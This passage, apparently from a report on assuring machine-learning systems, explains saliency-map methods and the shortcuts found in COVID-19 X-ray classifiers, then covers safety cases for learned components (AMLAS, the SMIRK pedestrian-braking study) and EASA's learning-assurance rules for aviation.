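Nobody can read a network with millions of weights this way, so researchers use a separate calculation to explain its output afterwards. For images, the explanation is often a saliency map, which colours each pixel according to its influence on the output. Such an explanation can be wrong about how the network works. A readable model avoids this problem because its workings are visible, though its predictions about patients can still be wrong.

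The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes when one pixel changes slightly. The gradient can miss an important pixel. Suppose that brightening a pixel from 0 to 0.5 raises the output from 0 to 1, and brightening it further has no effect. At full brightness the gradient is zero, although the output would drop to 0 if the pixel were black.

A method called Expected Gradients avoids this by comparing the image x with a set of reference images x′. The score of pixel i is

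the average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

To calculate it, a program picks a reference image and a random number α between 0 and 1, then blends the reference with the original image. An α of 0 gives the reference and an α of 1 gives the original. The program measures the gradient for pixel i in the blend and multiplies it by the difference in that pixel's brightness between the original and the reference. It repeats this many times with different references and values of α, and averages the results.

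In the example above, with a black reference pixel, the gradient is 2 for half of the blends and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1. The difference in brightness is also 1, which gives the pixel a score of 1, the amount by which it raised the output. But the score depends on the choice of references, and a pixel that has the same brightness in the image and in every reference scores zero, however strongly the network depends on it.

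### What the COVID-19 networks had learned

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these teams took their positive images from one source and their negatives from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of a label on the X-ray, would then separate the two groups perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what they learned. The first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The second used 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays, all from the region around Valencia in Spain, so the researchers expected fewer accidental differences between positive and negative images.

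The researchers tested each network on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other one. Results on the same dataset were excellent, but networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second, the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the loss is measured from 0.5, a nearly perfect network would drop to about 0.75.

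The researchers ruled out some other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better. X-rays from publications might show clearer signs of disease than those of Spanish patients with a positive laboratory test, but the drop remained when the researchers counted as positive only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues then used Expected Gradients to look for the cause. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The style of these letters differed between the positive and negative images. Other maps highlighted arrows, the diaphragm or the edges of the image.

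As a further check, the researchers trained a generative network to make negative images look positive, and the reverse. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed letters and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

Both methods only suggested causes, so the researchers edited X-rays by hand and measured the effect. In one test, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. In another, they moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. For comparison, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The table shows the change in the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the last column is derived from the study's p-values.

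| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the negative image's letters | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image given the positive image's letters | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

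These effects are very large for changes unrelated to disease. But they come from individual images, so they do not measure how often such cues decided the diagnosis.

The test on the other dataset had already exposed a fault, and the explanations helped identify its causes. The researchers also found cues that such a test could miss. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. If COVID-19 patients at two hospitals are more often men, a network can use sex as a cue and still do well at the second hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of disease, which is plausible, although they did not measure that share directly.

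They argue that developers should have to use explainable AI before a medical model enters clinical use. The decisive step in their own study, however, was a black-box test in which they changed the input and measured the output. The saliency maps were valuable because they narrowed down which changes to try.

### Checking the data as well as the network

Reliance on accidental cues, which researchers call shortcut learning, continued after the first COVID-19 networks. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, describes software for finding problems in X-ray collections before training. According to the paper, shortcut learning also affects models for other diseases, and adding more data does not necessarily help.

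Another approach is to test the dataset for particular cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each respond to one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a classifier can separate positive images from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither was in three collections curated by medical professionals. This result favours careful data collection, though the test rules out only the cues it covers.

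A saliency map that highlights plausible areas does not rule out a biased dataset either. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify them. The areas that influenced the classification included those that radiologists considered potentially important, but results differed between internal and external data, which indicated bias in the dataset.

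### Testing the explanations themselves

A saliency map can look convincing just because it traces object outlines, which an edge detector can do without the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed checking whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

One check replaces the network's weights with random values, either cumulatively through the layers or in one layer at a time, and compares the new maps with the originals. For a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. If a map stays much the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it cannot help find faults in what the network learned. The other check compares the network's maps with those from a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels, which should also differ.

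According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that two established methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced saliency maps that did not depend on the model's weights or the training data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the test behind this result. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random network.

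The result of the check therefore depends partly on the images, so failing it does not prove that a method is useless. Passing it is also only weak evidence that the method works, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

Developers of newer methods have adopted the check. In *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), the maps for an image classifier became less like the originals as the researchers randomised more layers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for a network designed to let people read each image patch's contribution, although the maps looked closer to the originals on one measure than on another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both checks to networks that locate objects, such as pedestrian detectors.

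For safety, it matters more whether an explanation can lead people to a cue they do not already suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artificial cues in training images to produce networks that verifiably relied on them. They then tested saliency-type methods, rankings of the training images that most influenced an output, and concept activation, which uses the network's internal representations.

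To apply concept activation, researchers collect images with and without a concept, such as a letter marker, and find the direction in the network's internal activity that best separates them. They then measure how the output changes as the activity moves in that direction. This can reveal that the classifier relies on something no single pixel represents, but researchers have to think of the concept first.

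None of the three kinds of explanation was effective when the user did not know the cue, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The saliency-type methods also falsely indicated reliance on a planted cue in networks that did not use it.

DeGrave and colleagues had an easier task because they had seen a poor result on the other dataset, the letters were plainly visible, and Zech and colleagues had already found a similar problem. The sharpness cue in COVIDx is more like the blurred background. A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered, so a reviewer who sees the lungs highlighted cannot tell whether the network used signs of disease there or the sharpness of the picture.

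*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable to some added explanations. It compares explanations from networks that rely on a planted cue with explanations from networks that do not. A difference between them would mean that the explanations contain useful information, but a doctor looking at a single map might still miss it. A hospital also has no cue-free version of its network for comparison.

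### A jet engine and a ventilator

The 2022 review by Silva Neto and colleagues includes much earlier work on readable networks by Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, they observed that developers typically limited neural networks in safety-critical systems to giving advice. Kurd and Kelly wanted to make networks acceptable for more demanding tasks, such as controlling a jet engine.

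Kurd and Kelly's network consisted of fuzzy rules, which use graded categories, for example "if the speed is high, reduce the fuel slightly". Experts wrote rules for the intended behaviour, and training refined them within fixed limits. In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, Kurd and Kelly (2007) argue that certifiers could then analyse the network's behaviour as well as test it. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) describes a simulated engine in which the results supported the design's safety. According to the review, the design met the requirements to avoid overspeed, overheated turbine blades and surge, a disturbance of the airflow that can destroy the engine.

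Kurd, Kelly and colleagues later identified a weakness in the fixed limits. *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control* gives the example of an engine that normally keeps a 6.6% margin from surge. If the aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision, a 1% margin may be safer. The researchers also considered it impractical for engineers to work out such limits for controllers with several inputs. Engineers could read the rules without knowing which ones would be safe in every situation.

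The review's hospital example concerns extubation, the removal of a patient's breathing tube. Removing it too early can leave the patient unable to breathe adequately, while waiting too long prolongs the risks of ventilation. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia and colleagues (2021) used explanations to examine a network that advises on this decision, and showed where the results counted as evidence in a safety argument. A network can depend on all the right measurements and still give bad advice, and the paper concludes that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety on their own.

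### Should developers use readable models from the start?

Jia and colleagues also discuss computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an added explanation cannot match a network perfectly, because a perfect explanation would make the network unnecessary. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful measurements. Silva Neto and colleagues similarly argue that if engineers could properly understand a large network's internals, they could have built a simpler model instead.

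Models that are easier to read can perform somewhat worse. In one study in the review, Nahata and colleagues predicted driving risk from 1,118 hours of automated driving. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, performed better than single trees but are harder to read.

That result leaves the dispute open because it compares only tree-based models. When a neural network outperforms a readable model, part of its advantage may come from shortcuts. The COVID-19 networks did extremely well on internal test data, but much of that performance came from cues that failed elsewhere, so a fair comparison needs data from other hospitals. When the inputs are a few clinical measurements, building a readable model and measuring the difference takes little work, and developers who choose the network should be able to show how patients benefit from that choice.

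For images, the choice is less clear. DeGrave and colleagues tried a logistic regression, but its inputs were 1,024 features extracted by a large network, which no doctor could interpret. Its performance dropped as much as the full network's. Even a network with readable image patches shows only where the evidence was, and a radiologist must still work out what the network detected there.

### Explanations in a safety argument

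An experiment that confirms what an explanation suggested is strong evidence of a fault. The letter swap showed that the COVID-19 network did not base its diagnoses only on the lungs. Developers can respond by collecting positive and negative images in the same way, as DeGrave and colleagues recommend, and then repeating the swap on the retrained network.

An explanation that reveals no fault is much weaker evidence. A reviewer might inspect saliency maps for 300 randomly chosen X-rays and find nothing suspicious. Even if every map were accurate and the reviewer never missed a cue, the 3/n rule would only show that the network relies on wrong cues in less than about 1% of such images. The 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues gives good reason to doubt both conditions when nobody suspects the cue. Developers therefore still need tests at new hospitals and monitoring after release, even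 when the maps look sensible.

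## Lifecycle assurance: the safety case for a pedestrian detector

Tests, monitors, proofs and explanations each support a limited conclusion about a learned component. Developers usually combine such evidence from the whole lifecycle in a structured argument called a safety case. Waymo says it uses this kind of argument to approve its releases.

### A small safety case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as a test report, and an argument explains why those facts support the claim. A very small case for a car that brakes for pedestrians might look like this:

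- Claim: on rural roads in daylight, the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- Evidence: it missed about 3% in test images that its developers had never seen.
- Argument: the images represent the people and roads the car will meet, so the miss rate in use should be similar.

A reviewer may accept the test result and still reject the argument, for example because the test images include no road workers. A full safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe on these roads", and breaks it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

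Lee and colleagues explain why a safety case is harder to make for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. Developers lack a complete specification and often discover what an AI system can do only after training it. Traditional safety cases are also written for a design that stays fixed after certification, but an outside supplier may make updates to an AI model that the owner doesn't control. A carmaker that trains its own detector for one task avoids the supplier problem, but still has to revise the safety case whenever it retrains the network.

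### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out how to build the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a partial argument based on that evidence.

The first stage, scoping, determines which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet. This depends on the rest of the system, so the requirements for the camera network may be less strict if a radar can also detect pedestrians or a driver can brake. In the second stage, developers make these requirements measurable. For example, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" might become a rule that each bounding box must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

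The third stage deals with data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* illustrates completeness with a network that recognises 43 road signs. Combining the signs with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction gives 16,856 cases. Developers can rarely collect images of them all, but they have to identify the gaps and justify them. As an example of imbalance, the guidance cites a model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men.

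In the fourth stage, developers train candidate networks, compare them on internal test data and record their decisions. In the fifth stage, verification, testers sufficiently independent of the developers check every safety requirement by testing, formal verification or both. They use data the developers have not seen and look for realistic ways to make the network fail. In the sixth stage, deployment, the network is put into the complete system and tested there. If a stage reveals a problem, the developers return to an earlier one.

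AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. It also deals mainly with networks trained on labelled data before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to components that learn by trial and error. Its example is a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle and spend as little time as possible in unsafe zones.

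### SMIRK and its operating conditions

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car. The researchers, from Swedish research institutes and companies, published the code, the data and the whole safety case. They believe theirs was the first complete use of AMLAS by people who had not developed it.

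SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network with about 7.5 million parameters then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution detector checks the image, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the operational design domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on single-lane rural roads with clear markings and no other traffic, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. At most one pedestrian is present, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The system is not designed to detect people sitting or lying on the road.

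### From a missed pedestrian to a test result

The analysis identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake when nobody is there, which the researchers call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to deal with, since the driver can still brake but has almost no chance of counteracting sudden braking.

The system requirement addresses both hazards by requiring SMIRK to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To prevent missed pedestrians, the next requirement says the component must identify a pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in that time. The researchers then set measurable limits, including a maximum of 7% of images in which the network may miss a pedestrian within 50 metres.

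The 7% limit is based on earlier research, and a related requirement for 93% accuracy takes its figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that figure in a feasibility study and in system tests but did not derive it from an acceptable accident rate. Meeting the limit therefore shows that the network performs as specified, but the case for the specification itself is weaker.

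The safety case links the 7% limit to a requirement that the images include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain. The simulator had eight human figures. The researchers ran each through 616 scenarios, varying speed, direction and distance, for a total of 4,928. They trained the network on three figures: a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes and a man in a business suit. They used two others for internal testing. The remaining three, a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, appeared only in the verification images.

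Using different figures for training and testing made the test harder, because the network had to recognise people it had not been trained on. But it also left the training images without children and construction workers, who are both part of the operational design domain. AMLAS calls for evidence that each data set meets its requirements, and the training set fails the requirement to include every type of pedestrian, even though the complete collection meets it.

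An independent team tested the network on 208,884 verification images, with these results.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

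The network alone easily met the limit for missed pedestrians but made too many false detections. About half of these were pyramids, one of the simple shapes the researchers used to provoke ghost braking. Most of the others were children the network had found but outlined badly. The out-of-distribution detector rejected all the simple shapes within 80 metres and brought false detections below the limit.

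### The construction worker

The detector also rejected real people. It raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, and added no misses beyond that distance in the test. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 (92%) involved the construction worker figure.

The overall miss rate was 3.2%, but the rate for the construction worker was an estimated 9%, above the 7% limit. This estimate is based on the three pedestrian figures used for verification going through identical scenarios, so each should account for about a third of the 87,012 images with a pedestrian within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues checked children separately because the network had trouble with them at long distances, and found a miss rate of only 0.81% within 50 metres. They did not publish the same calculation for the construction worker.

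The detector probably treated work clothes as unfamiliar because nobody in the training images wore them. It was required to reject input unlike the training data, so in that sense it worked as specified. The miss rate may understate the consequences, because SMIRK never accepts an object again once the detector has rejected it. One wrong rejection can prevent braking even if the network recognises the worker in every later image.

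When SMIRK rejects an image, the driver stays in charge. This can be a reasonable fallback for a driver assistance system, but a driverless car would need a different response to an unfamiliar object in its path.

The complete component failed the written requirement for five-image sequences, although the verification concluded that SMIRK had met every requirement. The requirement is that in 99% of sequences, the component misses a pedestrian in at most one of the five images. The component achieved 97.7%, which passed because the test accepted 97%.

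The researchers also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, four of them with the construction worker. SMIRK began braking in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the car was travelling at 16 m/s and the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards it. The car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. Hard braking over that distance should have removed much of the speed, so the result needs a better explanation. The test still counted as a pass because SMIRK only had to start braking.

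### What SMIRK's developers do not claim

Borg and colleagues say nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They have not systematically analysed how much of the safety case would carry over to real vehicles, but expect the work on data and deployment to change the most. The simulated scenes contain only what the researchers put there, so the network saw far fewer harmless objects than it would through a real camera. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the simple shapes shared another, which may have affected the system tests. In earlier work, the researchers found that very similar tests can give considerably different results in different simulators.

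The researchers claim to have provided sufficient evidence that the learned component is safe within its operational design domain. The results for the construction worker weaken that claim. Outsiders can see this only because the researchers published their requirements, data and detailed results, which few manufacturers do.

In a 2022 review, Silva Neto and colleagues found that most proposed lifecycles came without a worked application. This has partly changed. Besides SMIRK and the reinforcement learning example, Lee and colleagues apply their own method to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, and list other recent safety cases, including one for prostate cancer diagnosis. These examples show that developers can carry out the methods, but they are much weaker evidence that the resulting systems are safer, and SMIRK has run only in simulation.

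### Standards and rules for road vehicles

SMIRK's developers combined AMLAS with ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a working camera system failing to recognise a person. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Neither ISO standard was written specifically for learned components, which newer documents address more directly.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 and revised in a third edition in 2023, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. It requires a safety case for the whole product and an independent assessment of that case. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that developers must consider. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test mileage, so developers must justify their own criteria.

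ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements the two ISO standards for vehicles that use AI. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the preparation and checking of data, the assurance argument and monitoring after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. In a survey published a month earlier, Ullrich and colleagues had judged that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards on data and the whole lifecycle. The new specification addresses both, but following it is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

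A draft UN regulation would require manufacturers to present a safety case before selling automated vehicles in the countries that apply it. The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it forward for a vote in June. Manufacturers would also have to show that they have a sound safety management system. Authorities would check the evidence through track and road tests, and manufacturers would have to monitor their vehicles in use and report safety problems.

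### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case describes one version of a system in one setting. Both ISO 26262 and UL 4600 require developers to identify and update the parts of the case that a change affects. According to *Safety Case Maintenance* by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, neither standard explains how to do this in practice, and engineers do it by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes. It is difficult because a change to one part of the software can break an older function elsewhere, as happened in Waymo's school-bus fault.

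Cârlan and colleagues reviewed 65 papers published between 2000 and 2020 and found 26 approaches that automate part of the work. Most flag more of the safety case than a change affects, so engineers still have to check each warning. Only two estimate the size of the effect. None specifically deals with a change in the operating environment, such as when a robotaxi company enters a new city.

Retraining makes the problem worse. If SMIRK's developers added construction workers to the training data, they would have to repeat the tests for the other figures, retrain the out-of-distribution detector, and check that it still rejected pyramids.

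### Do safety cases make systems safer?

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Its recently completed safety case was supposed to identify dangers such as fuel leaking near hot pipes.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called this safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It contained many errors and missed the key dangers. The people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work largely as paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the accident. He wanted to keep the method but shorten it and focus it on risks, and he proposed the name "risk case".

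The Nimrod accident shows that a safety case can give false confidence, but one accident cannot show whether safety cases help on average. For the 2017 NASA report *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the benefits. Readers can learn from such evidence how a safety case might help, for instance by exposing a missing test, but not how much of the benefit comes from the safety case itself rather than from the careful engineers who tend to write good ones.

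NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined methods for calculating how much confidence a safety case deserves. They found that proponents usually supported these methods with an example that gave a plausible result, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past projects, and that the methods could also give implausible results. A direct experiment on reviewers would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant known flaws in several safety cases, give some reviewers the structured argument and others only the underlying documents, and count the flaws each group found. SMIRK's mismatch between 99% and 97% would be a realistic flaw to plant.

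### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She thinks engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. The Nimrod team's belief that the aircraft was safe anyway is a clear example of the bias she describes.

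Supporters of safety cases have responded by making doubts part of the argument. In Assurance 2.0, an approach by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, developers must record and answer defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. For the claim that SMIRK recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance, one defeater would be that the out-of-distribution detector may reject pedestrians wearing clothes missing from the training images. Answering it would have required the miss rate for each figure, which would have exposed the problem with the construction worker. This works only if someone thinks of the doubt, so reviewers who did not build the system should also suggest defeaters.

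Developers can also choose measurements that can refute a claim after release. UL 4600 calls these safety performance indicators. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a car misses at most one road worker in 1,000 encounters. If the fleet records five misses in its first 1,000 encounters, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a rate of one in 1,000 would produce five or more misses less than 0.4% of the time. The developers then have to correct the system or restrict its use, even if nobody has been hurt.

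An indicator needs a threshold that developers set in advance, since they could otherwise explain away each bad result. It also needs a reliable way to detect the failure. A car that fails to detect a road worker may record nothing unusual unless a driver brakes, another sensor picks up the person or someone reviews the video. For the most serious failures, a single event should be enough to reopen the safety case, because waiting for several may be unacceptable.

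## Lifecycle assurance in regulation: machine learning in aircraft

A carmaker can choose most of the criteria in its safety case, but an avionics maker has less freedom because a regulator must approve its equipment before anyone may install it in a certified aircraft. Since 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on what evidence to require when that equipment includes a neural network.

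For conventional aviation software, regulators rely on the DO-178C standard, which requires engineers to trace each function to a documented requirement and test it. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers also check what happens after equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. They cannot trace a neural network's functions in this way because "the implementation is learned, rather than designed", as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts it in a quotation from AIN's sponsored article *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025).

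### What learning assurance asks for

Learning assurance, EASA's substitute for the missing trace, requires developers to justify the data and training that produced the network's weights, and then verify the result. EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops camera systems for aircraft. Their first joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, came out in March 2020, and a second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021, according to EASA.

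The first project led to a W-shaped development process, which Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes as an extension of the conventional V. Developers go from requirements to tests twice. The first V ends with a trained and validated model. In the second, developers implement the model on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again.

Developers of a network that detects other aircraft in camera images first define its operational design domain, which might specify daylight, visibility above 5 km and any aircraft from a glider to an airliner. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a procedure for deriving the domain of the learned component. For PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks, the procedure produced a more detailed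 domain than earlier work on the same task had. The extra detail should help reviewers notice missing data, but it doesn't show that the domain matches the conditions the aircraft will meet.

The domain then determines which data the developers need. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and for evidence that the data are representative. If the domain includes white gliders over snow, for instance, the developers need enough images of them.

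EASA also wants evidence of generalisation, which means that the network performs about as well on new inputs as it did in development. A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows what a separate test set can establish. If the n test images are independent and come from the same distribution as the images in service, then with 95% confidence

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

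With 10,000 images, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a network that misses 2% of the aircraft in the test would miss at most 3.2% in service. Reducing the term to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images. Consecutive video frames from one flight are far from independent, so an hour of video counts as many fewer images than it has frames. The bound does not hold under distribution shift.

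The second V is necessary because the program on the aircraft differs slightly from the model the developers trained. To run the model on a small computer, they may round its 32-bit weights to 8 bits, which can move a detection from just above the threshold to below it. One certification requirement is therefore that the model's behaviour is verifiably preserved, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a processor design for neural networks. At this stage, engineers are working with ordinary code and hardware again, so they can use DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254.

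A reviewer can thus trace the requirement to detect gliders to the glider images, then to the results on separate test flights, and finally to the same tests on the aircraft's computer. Tracing conventional code also exposes functions that nobody asked for. The trace for a network does not cover its weights, so a test set reveals an unwanted behaviour only if one of the images triggers it. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) lists guarantees against such an "unintended function" among the main challenges.

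That document also made learning assurance binding for the first time. EASA's concept papers set out the objectives in detail but are only guidance. However, EASA can impose a special condition on a project where the existing rules do not adequately cover a novel feature. The document is a special condition for small aeroplanes, and it requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective of the first concept paper. The AMLAS method involves much of the same evidence, but its developers have no power to refuse certification.

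### From assistance to advanced automation

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels according to the role of the human user. At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information but has no direct contact with a user and no link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person, for example by alerting a pilot to a glider, which the pilot then avoids. At Level 2, it decides or acts under human oversight, for example by turning the aircraft away while the pilot can still intervene. At Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation, people intervene little or not at all in real time.

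EASA scales its objectives by criticality as well as by level, because the level does not indicate how dangerous a failure would be. An assistant that gives a pilot wrong information during a landing in fog could be more dangerous than an automatic function that only adjusts the cabin temperature. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little.

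### The rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposal for general rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and contains detailed specifications for aviation. AVweb reports that these cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses.

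The general framework will take effect in particular fields, such as aircraft design or aerodromes, only through a second proposal. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date, but in September 2026 AVweb still described that proposal as upcoming. Until then, applicants depend mostly on special conditions.

EASA's guidance is further ahead than its rules. On 3 June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. This version adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or logic. Reinforcement learning changes what a reviewer has to examine, because the component usually learns from a simulator and a reward instead of labelled images. An unrealistic simulator or a badly chosen reward does the same damage as a bad dataset. At Level 3, EASA (2026) expects operations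 in which the human user is remote or absent, so developers could no longer rely on a pilot to catch the system's mistakes.

EASA leaves much of the detailed method to an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing it around the W-shaped process, with regulators taking part. EASA will probably accept the standard as a means of compliance, so a developer who follows it would also meet the rules. In September 2025, *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* described the standard as still in development, and EASA's overview of its AI work a year later does not mention it.

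The FAA has published a roadmap for AI safety assurance, but it was still developing guidance in July 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Like EASA, it wants to extend existing certification principles, not replace them. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they fly from systems that continue to learn in service. So far it has dealt with applications individually. In April 2022, according to Daedalean, the FAA set out its position on the company's neural network in an issue paper, and EASA did the same in a certification review item. Warwick observes in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation* that the two sides struggle to harmonise their aviation rules because they make them so differently.

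### PilotEye, a learned traffic detector

Daedalean's first product to go through this process is PilotEye, which it developed with the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne. A camera on a light aircraft films the sky ahead, and a neural network detects aircraft, birds and parachutes, including those that transmit no position signal. The system alerts the pilot, who decides what to do. According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to existing aircraft models, and EASA is validating the work in parallel.

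The expected date has slipped several times. Daedalean's *The vision of the future AI enhanced cockpit* (2022) announced a launch in 2023, and Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025. At the Paris air show in June 2025, Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said he was aiming for the end of that year (Scerri, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, 2025). EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, then said an AI-based traffic detection system might get its certificate early in 2026 (CAPA, *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*).

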